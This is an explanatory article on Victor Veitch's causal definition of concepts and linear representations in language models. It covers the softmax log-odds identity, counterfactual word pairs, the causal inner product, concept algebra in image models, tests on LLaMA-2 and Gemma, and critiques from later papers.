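# Victor Veitch's causal definition of a concept and what it means for a representation to be linear

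## What people mean when they call a representation linear

A language model turns a prompt into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and uses them to predict the next word. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of these vectors. A high-level concept is roughly what a person would recognise as a concept, such as whether a text is in French or English, or whether the person it describes is a man or a woman. The hypothesis is appealing mostly because, if a concept is a direction, simple algebra is enough to detect it (measure how far a vector points that way) and to change it (push the vector further along). Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) give this as the reason to care about the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

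Victor Veitch first wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true. In a short talk in December 2023, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, he said that he "quickly abandoned trying to decide whether or not it was true" and had turned to asking what it means. Researchers were using "linear" in at least three different senses, and it was not obvious why the three should go together.

Veitch teaches statistics and data science at the University of Chicago and holds a research post at Google. His research combines machine learning with causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with causes rather than correlations. Kiho Park worked on the 2024 paper as Veitch's doctoral student, and Yo Joong Choe worked on it as a postdoctoral fellow at Chicago before moving to the business school INSEAD.

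### The last step of a language model

Take the prompt "He is the". The model passes it through a stack of layers and ends up with a single vector λ, the context embedding. The model also stores one vector γ(y) for each word y that it can output, the unembedding vector of that word. (Real models output tokens, which are sometimes fragments of words, but whole words will do here.) To score a word, the model takes the dot product λ·γ(y): it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total over the vocabulary:

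P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

The denominator is the same for every word, so people usually drop it and write P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

It helps to compare two words at a time. Suppose the model gives "queen" a probability of 0.3 and "king" a probability of 0.1. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm, about 1.1, is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". Log-odds of zero mean that the two words are equally likely, and negative log-odds favour "king". Put the softmax formula into the ratio and the denominators cancel, which leaves

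log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

So the log-odds are a linear function of λ, with the difference between the two word vectors as the coefficients. This follows from the softmax for any pair of words, even unrelated ones like "king" and "gravel". A hypothesis about concepts must therefore include a further claim, for instance that "king"/"queen" and "man"/"woman" give the *same* direction.

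The equation also holds only at the last layer. A vector from the middle of the network goes through many more nonlinear steps before the inner product with any γ, so moving it in a straight line need not change any log-odds linearly. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers, where much of the experimental work on linear representations takes place.

### Subspace, measurement, intervention

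The oldest usage comes from word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" is nearly parallel to "woman" minus "man", and that other such pairs line up with them. Park and colleagues call this the *subspace* meaning, in which the concept male/female is a line through the origin and the difference within every such pair lies along it. How well the pattern holds depends a good deal on which words you test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" but below 30% on a larger benchmark.

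People who study what a network's internal vectors contain tend to mean *measurement* instead. They collect texts, label each one as French or English, record the model's vector λ for each, and fit a linear probe. The probe is a linear classifier with a weight vector β and an offset b, and its output β·λ + b estimates the log-odds that the text to come is French. If the probe predicts well on new texts, they call the concept linearly represented and take β as its representation. The probe's success can depend on how the experimenter phrases the label. Lee and colleagues discuss a network that learned from records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%.

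In the *intervention* meaning, adding a suitable steering vector v to the model's vector controls one attribute of the output without changing anything else. For example, adding v makes the model continue in French where it would have continued in English, but doesn't affect whether the text is about a man or a woman. The requirement that nothing else change is important because adding almost any large enough vector alters the output somehow. A common way to compute v is to average the model's vectors over texts that have the attribute and subtract their average over texts that lack it.

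### Why one meaning does not give you the others

Whether word differences are parallel depends only on the stored table of γ vectors, so one can check it without running the model. Parallel differences don't seem to imply anything about how λ differs between French and English contexts.

A direction in λ that works for measurement can fail for intervention. Suppose the first entry of λ is 1 when the next word will be French and 0 otherwise, every word's γ has the same first entry, and the model selects French words through the other entries. A probe that uses only the first entry of λ then predicts French perfectly. But adding to that entry doesn't change the model's output probabilities, because it changes every word's score by the same amount and the softmax cancels a shared change.

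Another reason to doubt that the probe β and the steering vector v are interchangeable is that they change differently under a change of coordinates, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. If we multiply the first entry of every λ by ten and divide the first entry of every γ by ten, every dot product of a λ with a γ stays the same, so the model makes identical predictions. But we now have to multiply the first entry of the steering vector by ten to keep its effect, and divide the first entry of the probe by ten to keep its reading. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general version of this argument in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A steering vector is a displacement, while a probe is a function that turns a vector into a number, and the two transform in opposite ways when the coordinates change. Anyone who trains a probe and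 then adds β to the model's vector has therefore chosen a coordinate system, probably without noticing. Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family of claims".

This seems to matter in practice. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a series of directions in three open models, running from one that separates two classes of text cleanly to the difference between the class averages. They scored each direction on how well it detects a concept and on how far it shifts the model's behaviour, holding the disturbance to unrelated text fixed. For truthfulness, the best detecting direction ranked a random true answer above a random false one at least 96% of the time, but it moved the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. The best steering directions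 lay nearer the difference of averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detector steered about as well as the difference of averages, and a direction in between often did better than either, though much of that gain disappeared when they used matching texts for detection and steering. Their detectors come from a formula, so the results do not strictly cover probes trained in the usual way.

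In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) expected to find tasks where the right answer can be read from a model's vectors but steering fails. Across twelve simple tasks (plurals, antonyms, capital cities and so on) and six models, this happened in 3 of 72 combinations. In 10 of the 72, steering worked but the model's own output layer, applied to the vectors at each intermediate layer, could not recover the answer. A small nonlinear network recovered it in five of those ten, and nothing Nadaf tried worked in the other five. These results call for some caution because Nadaf counts any accuracy above 10% as success and took the readings from prompts without steering. Nadaf suggests that the steering vectors carry something like an instruction ("give the plural") rather than the answer, which would make the mismatch less surprising. Even so, a working steering vector is poor evidence that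 the answer can be read from the model's vectors.

Both experiments worked at intermediate layers, where the softmax equation gives no direct help.

Even if the model's vector literally *is* a sum of concept directions, a working linear probe is not guaranteed. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* for a vector built by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by the feature's value. If at most k of m possible features are present in any text, a nonlinear method can recover all their values from a vector with on the order of k·log(m/k) entries. For linear probes, the factor k in that formula becomes something close to k². Leaving logarithms aside, ten times as many features at once requires about ten times the entries for the nonlinear method and about a hundred times for linear probes. A vector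 between those two sizes can therefore store its features linearly even though linear probes cannot recover them.

### Observing and changing

Causal inference has long had terms for this kind of gap. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a note from UCLA, sorts questions by whether they involve seeing, doing or imagining. What a symptom tells us about a disease is a question about seeing, because the two occur together and one predicts the other. Whether an aspirin will cure a headache is a question about doing. Predictive success alone can't answer it, since suppressing a symptom can leave the disease unchanged. Similarly, a probe's accuracy is evidence of the seeing kind, so it can't establish by itself whether steering will work, which is a question about doing.

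Imagining means asking about a *counterfactual*, which is the same case with one thing changed. Suppose the next word was "king". If the person had been a woman and everything else had stayed the same, the word would presumably have been "queen". If only the language had changed, from English to French, it would presumably have been "roi".

Veitch also borrows the term *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that influences what they do observe. With the prompt "He is the", the observed data are the prompt and the next word. The sex of the person under discussion isn't recorded, but the prompt affects it, and it affects whether the next word is "king" or "queen". Veitch and his co-authors define a concept as a latent variable that one can change on its own, and from that definition they derive how the subspace, measurement and intervention meanings connect at the last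 layer. In the talk, Veitch added that a concept only has to be something that people can vary and that coherently affects the output, and that it need not have any standing "for the model".

### A popular phrase

The ambiguity may matter more now that the phrase is common. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers that use the words "linear representation hypothesis" and found 2 new ones in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The earliest result, from 1976, is about people picturing quantities along a mental number line. These counts show how popular the phrase has become in a field that was itself growing fast, but they don't measure how well the evidence supports the hypothesis.

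Lee and colleagues sorted a selection of papers by how they use the linear representation hypothesis, with some papers in more than one group. Nearly forty use it to justify a linear tool such as a probe or a steering vector. Eleven offer supporting examples, six offer counterexamples, and one investigates when the hypothesis holds and when it fails. If the hypothesis turns out to be false for the model in one of the nearly forty, that doesn't invalidate the paper's results, but it weakens the reason for choosing a linear tool, particularly if nobody tried a nonlinear one.

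Lee and colleagues think that much of the confusion comes from failing to separate two claims, that a model *forms* a representation from which one can read a concept linearly, and that the model *uses* that representation when it produces its output. Probes can test whether the model forms the representation, but it takes an intervention to show that the model uses it. They also point out that the theorems, including those of Veitch's group, cover the last layer, while experiments keep finding the clearest probes and the most effective steering in the middle layers. A last-layer theorem therefore does not justify a probe at layer 15.

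Veitch's group writes in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) that methods built on linear representations are "often brittle" and have usually not been competitive with fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training it further. The group attributes this to an incomplete understanding of what the linear structure is.

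## A concept as something that can be changed on its own

You can translate a sentence from English into French and keep its meaning, or make it about a woman instead of a man and keep it in English. Park and colleagues' 2024 paper bases its definition of a concept on examples like these. It represents each concept with a latent variable W, called a concept variable. The prompt X causes W, and W causes the next word Y. For the prompt "He is the", W might be the sex of the person, with 0 for male and 1 for female.

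Setting W to each of its values gives the *counterfactual outputs* Y(W=0) and Y(W=1), or Y(0) and Y(1) for short. These are the words that would come next if the person were male and if the person were female, with everything else unchanged. For a monarch they are "king" and "queen", and for an otherwise unspecified adult they are "man" and "woman". A concept therefore has a list of such pairs, and the group treats (Y(0), Y(1)) as a random draw from that list. Readers can see what the group means by male/female by looking at the list, which is easier than agreeing on a definition.

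The notation male⇒female specifies an order, which matters once a vector represents the concept. The step from "king" to "queen" is the reverse of the step from "queen" to "king", so the vector for female⇒male points the opposite way.

Visible words can specify a hidden variable only if they reveal its value. The 2024 paper assumes that they do, so if the output is "king", then W = 0. This assumption fails for many English words. In their 2026 paper on softmax geometry, Park and colleagues handle these words by dividing the vocabulary into counterfactual pairs and neutral words. After "He is my", the word "father" has the counterpart "mother", but "friend" has none. An ideal change from male to female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

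The definition does not refer to the inside of the model, and Veitch has remarked that a concept needs no status there. People choose the concepts, and whether a model represents one of them as a direction is a separate question. The group tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, and only one failed, thing⇒part, whose pairs, such as "bus" and "seats", did not share a direction.

The lists don't strictly follow the definition, though. The group took most of its pairs from a published set of word analogies and from ChatGPT. One pair for frequent⇒infrequent is "bad" and "terrible", which differ in strength as well as in how common they are. One pair for thing⇒color is "ant" and "black", and it is hard to see what stays fixed between them. A direction computed from such pairs may still be useful, but it is weak evidence about a factor changed on its own.

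### Concept algebra

The concept variable first appeared in work on text-to-image models. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), including Veitch, begin *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* by supposing that the training data come from someone who looks at a picture, forms a mental summary of it and writes a caption. The summary includes whether the person in the picture is a man, but not whether pixel 14 is red. A concept variable is anything that one could work out from the summary. The caption writer therefore determines what counts as a concept, without a list of pairs.

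In this framework, a prompt gives a probability distribution over each concept's values rather than a single value. "A nurse" fixes the profession and makes a hospital background likely, while "a person" leaves the sex open. When Veitch's group gave Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, the prompt "a portrait of a mathematician", nearly all the pictures showed men. They then replaced only the part of the model's response that concerned sex with the corresponding part for "a person", and got both men and women.

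To see how they did this, one has to know a little about how Stable Diffusion works. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps. At each step the network computes a *score*, a vector that gives the change to the noisy picture that would most quickly make it more probable given the prompt. Suppose we want to change the style. Wang and colleagues compute scores for prompts that differ only in style, such as "a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a mathematician in Impressionist style", and subtract one from another. The differences span a subspace, which they take to represent style. They then keep the original prompt's score outside this subspace and use the new prompt's score inside it:

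s_edited = (I − Π) s[original prompt] + Π s[new prompt]

Here Π is projection, the operation that keeps only the part of a vector in the style subspace, and I − Π keeps the rest.

For a harder test, the group combined seven styles with seven subjects that rarely appear in them, making 49 pairs such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten people ranked the results by how well they matched the intended style and subject. They preferred concept algebra in 47.6% of cases, prompting the model directly for the combination in 16.2%, and concept composition, which adds the score for the style without restricting it to a subspace, in 16.4%. In the remaining 19.8%, they judged all three pictures bad.

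The result against concept composition is more interesting because the methods are similar apart from the subspace. But Wang and colleagues also used only the original prompt to guide the first fifth of the steps, to preserve the subject, and this choice may explain some of the advantage.

### When two concepts can vary freely

Changing sex "while everything else stays fixed" makes sense only if the other concepts can stay where they are. Park and colleagues therefore ask whether every value of one concept can occur together with every value of the other. If there is an output Y(W=w, Z=z) for each such combination, they call W and Z *causally separable*. Take sex as W and language as Z. That gives four outputs, which Park and colleagues set out in slides from December 2023:

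| | English (Z=0) | French (Z=1) |
|---|---|---|
| male (W=0) | king | roi |
| female (W=1) | queen | reine |

All four words exist, so the two concepts pass. Sex and capitalization pass as well, with "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen".

English⇒French and English⇒Russian can't be changed independently of each other. If both variables are 1, the word has to be both French and Russian. If only one is 1, the word has to be English and also either French or Russian. The only possible combination is the one in which both variables are 0, which means the word is English.

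Wang and colleagues had already used the term "causally separable" in a stricter sense. For them it must be possible to split the picture into a part y_W that depends only on W, a part y_Z that depends only on Z, and a remainder ξ that depends on neither. In symbols,

p(y_W, y_Z, ξ | w, z) = p(y_W | w) · p(y_Z | z) · p(ξ)

This makes the algebra work because the score comes from the logarithm of the probability, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. The score is therefore the sum of a term for W, a term for Z and a constant term, so one can replace the term for W without changing the term for Z.

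Veitch's group gives sex and species as a counterexample, with deer and humans as the two species. Part of a picture, such as fur or skin, may well show the species, but no part shows sex independently of species, because a male deer has antlers and a man does not. The group computed a sex subspace from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" and tried to use it to turn a portrait of a nurse into a portrait of a male nurse. The nurse's sex did not change. The theory predicts this failure, but a single demonstration is little evidence of how often such edits fail.

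The 2024 definition, from the language-model paper, requires only that every combination of the concepts exist. Sex and species in the same example are therefore causally separable, because "man", "woman", "buck" and "doe" are all words. They are not causally separable in the image-model paper, whose earlier definition also rules out any interaction between the concepts in the output. Under the later definition, whether the concepts interact is an empirical question about the model, namely whether the step from "man" to "woman" has the same direction as the step from "buck" to "doe". If it doesn't, sex has no single direction that covers both species, even though the two concepts are causally separable.

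Pictures cause a further problem, because a picture can show two values of a concept at once. In the 2026 paper, Park and colleagues apply the softmax formula to a model that matches captions to images, replacing the vocabulary with a fixed collection of images. For the concept dog⇒cat, a picture of a dog and a bicycle forms a pair with a picture of a cat and a bicycle. A picture containing both a dog and a cat has no counterpart, and it breaks the assumption that the output determines the value, because it shows both W = 0 and W = 1. Park and colleagues treat it as neutral, like "friend", so an ideal edit from dog to cat should leave its probability unchanged.

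### Concepts without an opposite

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model's answers shifted toward the bridge. Lee and colleagues object that the definition by counterfactual pairs does not naturally extend to such a concept. It is unclear what the other half of the pair would be. Pairing the bridge with the Brooklyn Bridge gives a contrast between two bridges, and pairing it with the Eiffel Tower gives a contrast between two landmarks. Neither pair isolates the property of being the Golden Gate Bridge as opposed to anything else.

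Veitch's group had noticed the problem with a simpler example, whether the output is about an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) distinguish a *contrast*, such as mammal⇒bird, from a *feature*, such as "is an animal", whose two values are "animal" and "not animal". They specify a feature with a set of words instead of a list of pairs. The set for "mammal" contains "dog", "cats", "Tiger" and so on. They call one attribute *subordinate* to another if its set lies inside the other's, as the set for "mammal" lies inside the set for "animal".

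Without pairs, it is no longer obvious what should stay fixed. If "dog" stops being an animal, for example, it isn't clear which word it should become. Veitch's group avoids this question by saying that a vector ℓ represents "animal" if adding it to the context embedding makes an animal word more likely and leaves certain other concepts unchanged. These are the concepts that are causally separable from "animal" and the ones subordinate to it, such as mammal⇒bird. Adding ℓ therefore doesn't change how likely a mammal is relative to a bird.

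This has a rather strong consequence. Adding ℓ to the context embedding λ raises the score of each word y by ℓ·γ(y), so the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" change by

ℓ·(γ(cat) − γ(dog))

The contrast between "cat" and "dog" is subordinate to "animal", so the change has to be zero, and the two words must have the same dot product with ℓ. In the group's phrase, "cat" is "exactly as much animal" as "dog". The same argument applies to any two animal words. Words for things that aren't animals must also share a single dot product with ℓ. One can set that value to zero, because subtracting the same vector from every γ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

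The shared value for the animal words then gives the vector a natural length, which a direction alone lacks, so features can be added and subtracted. The contrast mammal⇒bird is the "bird" vector minus the "mammal" vector. Where word pairs exist, the new definition agrees with the old one. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, is represented by a shape with one corner for each value.

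Park and colleagues do not expect a real model to satisfy any of this exactly. They tested how close Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, comes to it, using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They took the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words, and checked it on the other 30%. For most of the noun categories, the held-out words had dot products close to the predicted value, and random words had dot products near zero. When the group shuffled the word vectors, so that they no longer matched the words' meanings, the dot products for the held-out words also fell to around zero.

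They also added some of the vectors to the model's context embeddings. On average, the plant⇒animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words, an off-target concept, by only −0.06. But the second figure had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for a typical pair of one mammal word and one reptile word still changed by a factor of two or three, up or down.

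### Hierarchies and right angles

If adding the "animal" vector must not affect the choice between mammal and bird, we would expect it to be at right angles to the difference between the "bird" and "mammal" vectors. The group proves that this holds whenever all the vectors exist and angles are measured with the causal inner product. It also proves that the "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a component at right angles to it. In WordNet, the measured angles between a parent category's vector and the step from parent to child were close to right angles.

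How much this shows is less clear, because random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles anyway. The group's first control replaced the true parent with a random category, and the right angles disappeared. Lee and colleagues point out that this was bound to happen. If v is the child's vector and r is the random category's, then v·r is near zero, so (v − r)·r is close to minus the squared length of r. A better control estimated each vector from a separately chosen 70% of its words, so that overlap between the word sets could not produce right angles by itself. Under this control, the right angles remained with the real word vectors but not with the shuffled ones.

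The pattern seems real, but the definition may not be the reason for it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces it to how often words appear near one another in text. Vectors from word2vec, an older method based on such counts, already separate the branches of WordNet from coarse to fine, and language models follow much the same pattern. On this account, the hierarchy in the geometry is robust but doesn't have to come from concept directions that are exactly at right angles.

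### Words that are more than one token

Moving from pairs to sets only partly answers the Golden Gate Bridge objection. Lee and colleagues note that the definition still depends on causal separability. A more basic obstacle is that each vector γ belongs to a single token, while "Golden Gate Bridge" is several tokens, so no set of fifty single tokens means the Golden Gate Bridge. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) raises the same difficulty using the example that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. It extends the study of hierarchies to multi-token names and intermediate layers, whereas the theorems and tests of Veitch's group cover only the last layer.

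This limit rules out even ordinary pairs such as prince/princess, because LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess" and so has no vector γ(princess). The 2024 paper was left with 11 pairs for male⇒female, 5 for adjectives with and without "un-", and at most 63 for any concept. Park and colleagues could drop the split words, but they had no remedy for words whose tokens also appear inside other words. The French word "est" is also a piece of "estuary" and "estrange", so its vector reflects more than the French word, which adds noise to the English⇒French pairs.

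Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Frame Representation Hypothesis* that for most models, fewer than 1% of the entries in a multilingual version of WordNet are single tokens. That figure counts rare and common words equally, so it probably understates how much everyday English the pairs can cover. They propose representing a word by the ordered sequence of its token vectors and a concept by an average over such sequences. Order matters because the same tokens can form unrelated words. In Gemma 2, the tokens "ad" and "mit" form the English "admit" in that order and the Spanish "mitad" ("half") in reverse.

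## Defining a linear representation from counterfactual pairs

Park and colleagues give two definitions of when a model represents a concept linearly. One applies to the vectors γ of the words in the concept's counterfactual pairs, and the other applies to the vectors λ of contexts.

An invented model with four words and two-entry vectors is small enough to check both by hand:

| | English | French |
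|---|---|---|
| male | king (0, 0) | roi (1, 1) |
| female | queen (2, 0) | reine (3, 1) |

Suppose some prompt gives λ = (0, 0). All four words then score zero and each have probability 0.25, so the next word is female with probability 0.50 and French with probability 0.50.

### The direction between words

A vector γ̄_W is the *unembedding representation* of a concept W if every counterfactual pair satisfies

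γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄_W, with α > 0

The factor α can vary from pair to pair, so the differences may have different lengths, but they must all point the same way. In the four-word model, "queen" minus "king" and "reine" minus "roi" are both (2, 0), so (1, 0), or any positive multiple of it, represents male⇒female. The differences for English⇒French are both (1, 1).

Putting this definition into the softmax gives what the group calls the measurement theorem:

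log [P(Y(1) | λ) / P(Y(0) | λ)]
= λ·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))) (from the softmax)
= α (λ·γ̄_W) (from the definition)

If we know that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are a linear function of λ, with coefficients given by γ̄_W. (The paper's prose has "king" here, but the formula gives "queen".) The definition ensures that the same direction applies to every pair on the list.

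This definition is quite demanding because α is always positive, so a context that favours the female word in one pair has to favour it in all of them. After "The most powerful piece in chess is the", a model should give "queen" a much higher probability than "king". To meet the definition exactly, it would also have to give "woman" a higher probability than "man", although neither word is relevant to chess. Park and colleagues expect the definition to hold only approximately in practice.

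### The direction between contexts

Steering with γ̄_W can change other concepts besides the intended one. In the four-word model, adding γ̄_W = (1, 0) to λ changes the scores of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" to 0, 2, 1 and 3. This raises the probability of a female word from 0.50 to 0.88, as intended, but also raises the probability of a French word from 0.50 to 0.73, because (1, 0) has a nonzero dot product with (1, 1), the direction from English to French.

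The other definition rules this out by starting from pairs of contexts. The paper's example is "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", which should lead to different expectations about sex and the same expectations about everything else. Formally, two contexts λ₀ and λ₁ qualify if

P(W=1 | λ₁) > P(W=1 | λ₀) and P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀)

for every concept Z that is causally separable from W, meaning that the two can vary freely. A vector λ̄_W is the *embedding representation* of W if λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of it for every qualifying pair of contexts.

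Park and colleagues use the measurement theorem to turn these conditions on probabilities into conditions on vectors. The target concept becomes more likely only if λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0, and each off-target concept stays put only if λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0. The intervention theorem follows. If we add c times λ̄_W to any context, the log-odds within a pair for W change by αc(λ̄_W·γ̄_W), which increases with c. The log-odds within a pair for Z change by αc(λ̄_W·γ̄_Z), which is zero. (These are odds between paired words, and keeping them fixed does not in general fix probabilities over the whole vocabulary.)

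In the four-word model we need a vector that has a positive dot product with (1, 0) and a zero dot product with (1, 1). The vector (1, −1) qualifies, and so do its positive multiples. Adding it gives both male words a score of 0 and both female words a score of 2:

| Added to λ | P(female) | P(French) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0), the unembedding direction | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| (1, −1), the embedding direction | 0.88 | 0.50 |

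One off-target concept was enough to single out (1, −1) because the vectors have only two entries. LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096, so singling out a direction requires 4,095 concepts that are causally separable from W and whose directions, together with γ̄_W, span the space. The group's theorems assume that enough such concepts exist, but its experiments use only 27 concepts in total. With so few, many different vectors would leave the listed off-target concepts unchanged.

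### Why training does not fix the angles

It would be useful to calculate λ̄_W from γ̄_W, because word pairs are easy to collect but prompts that differ in exactly one respect are hard to find. In the four-word model, the two would coincide if male⇒female and English⇒French were at right angles, but their vectors, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are 45 degrees apart.

That angle depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rescaling one entry of every λ and γ in opposite ways is only the simplest change that leaves a model's predictions the same. We can multiply every γ by any invertible matrix A if we also multiply every λ by the transpose of A's inverse. We can also add the same vector to every γ. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't favor any of these versions.

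For example, we can move "roi" to (0, 1) and "reine" to (2, 1), leave the English words where they are, and replace every context (a, b) with (a, a + b). The model's predictions don't change, but male⇒female is now (1, 0) and English⇒French is (0, 1), which are at right angles. The steering vector (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), so the two representations of male⇒female now coincide.

Park and colleagues get the same effect by changing how they measure angles, without moving any vectors. An inner product assigns a number to two vectors and determines lengths and angles. The ordinary one is the dot product u·v, and others have the form u·Mv, where M is a suitable matrix. Two vectors are at right angles when their inner product is zero. They call an inner product *causal* if it puts the unembedding representations of any two causally separable concepts at right angles.

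Given a causal inner product, M γ̄_W is the embedding representation of W because it meets the two conditions required of λ̄_W. Its dot product with γ̄_W is positive, as any inner product requires, and its dot product with each off-target γ̄_Z is zero, by the definition of "causal".

To find M, the group makes an assumption about the vocabulary. If you pick a word at random from the list of all words and learn that it is French, that should tell you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption covers words drawn evenly from the vocabulary, since in running text French words might well be about men more often. Under it, M can be the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how much each entry varies across the vocabulary and how the entries vary together. For the four words,

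covariance = [[1.25, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]], inverse = [[1, −1], [−1, 5]]

Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse gives (1, −1), the steering vector we found by hand. Multiplying (1, 1) by it gives (0, 4), which raises the odds of French and doesn't affect sex.

This works cleanly because the vocabulary contains each combination of sex and language exactly once. If we add a fifth word, "souveraine", with the same vector as "reine", the recipe turns (1, 0) into a multiple of (3, −4). Adding that vector makes a female word more likely but a French word less likely. How well the recipe isolates a concept therefore depends on which words are in the vocabulary.

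The causal inner product is also not unique. In the four-word model, any matrix [[a, −a], [−a, c]] with c > a > 0 qualifies. They all map (1, 0) to a multiple of (1, −1), so the choice doesn't matter for steering, but it can change the angles between concepts that are *not* causally separable. In a space with d dimensions, the definition leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. The measurement and intervention theorems need no inner product. Yao and colleagues make a similar point about the linear representation hypothesis in general, arguing that the evidence for the hypothesis is where the choice of metric comes in.

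### The tests on LLaMA-2 and Gemma

The first tests, in 2023, used the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. To see whether the differences within pairs point the same way, the group left out one pair, averaged the differences over the concept's other pairs, and measured how far the left-out difference pointed along that average. It did the same with the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs lined up much better than the random ones. The exception, thing⇒part, had only 13 pairs, and it is hard to tell whether the model has no direction for this concept or the listed pairs don't all show the same concept.

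Random pairs are a weak baseline. The average of the differences is the average of the female words minus the average of the male words, so shuffling the pairs, for example by matching "king" with "actress", does not change it. The result is good evidence that the female words lie to one side of the male words, but weaker evidence that the differences are parallel to each other, which the definition requires.

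For steering, the group computed λ̄_W from the word pairs using the inverse covariance matrix. It tested the vectors on fifteen prompts, written by ChatGPT, for which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". Adding the male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and hardly changed those of "King" against "king". The capitalization vector raised the log-odds of "King" and hardly changed those of "queen", and the French⇒Spanish vector changed neither much. Testing many prompts adds little evidence, because adding a given vector at the last layer changes the log-odds between two given words by the same amount in every context.

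Whether "queen" actually becomes the model's first choice does depend on the prompt:

| Amount added | Top word after "Long live the" | Top word after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | king | king |
| 0.1 | Queen | king |
| 0.2 | queen | her |
| 0.3 | queen | woman |
| 0.4 | queen | woman |

After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" never ranks higher than second. The theorem only compares "queen" with "king", so this doesn't contradict it. The vector also raises "woman" and "her", and the definition doesn't determine how "queen" should rank against them. After a third prompt, "The prince matured and eventually became the", the top token is "em", the start of "emperor", at 0.2 and "queen" at 0.3.

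The group also measured the angles between all 27 directions. Under the estimated causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were close to right angles, with exceptions among the verb endings and among the languages. Capitalization was noticeably related to every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules while German capitalizes all nouns. The group also showed that a word's dot product with the male⇒female steering vector is uncorrelated with its dot product with the English⇒French one. But when M is the inverse covariance matrix, the covariance of these two dot products equals the causal inner product of the two directions, so this check repeats the angle measurement.

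To the group's surprise, ordinary angles also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, though the causal inner product did better in places. Under the ordinary inner product, frequent⇒infrequent was strongly related to many concepts it should be separable from, and English⇒French seemed unrelated to French⇒German. In Gemma-2B, only the causal angles reflected meaning. Park and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2's word vectors may happen to spread about equally in all directions, in which case the two inner products nearly agree. Gemma uses the same vectors to read words and to predict them, which may explain the difference. In their later paper on hierarchies, the predicted right angles between categories also disappeared in Gemma under the ordinary inner product.

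### Right angles by default

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that most of the geometry Veitch's group reports arises because random vectors with many entries tend to be nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors with n entries is typically about 1/√n away from zero, or 0.016 for LLaMA-2. Using the inverse covariance matrix makes right angles even more likely. It is equivalent to *whitening* the word vectors, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. If a vocabulary had no more words than the vectors have entries, whitening could put all the words at right angles to one another. The right angles predicted for hierarchies would then hold for any categories, including made-up ones.

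Golechha and colleagues applied the code from the paper on hierarchies to lists of emotion words, five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and random, untrained word vectors. All three produced similar right angles. Words for joy were almost unrelated to the direction for sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

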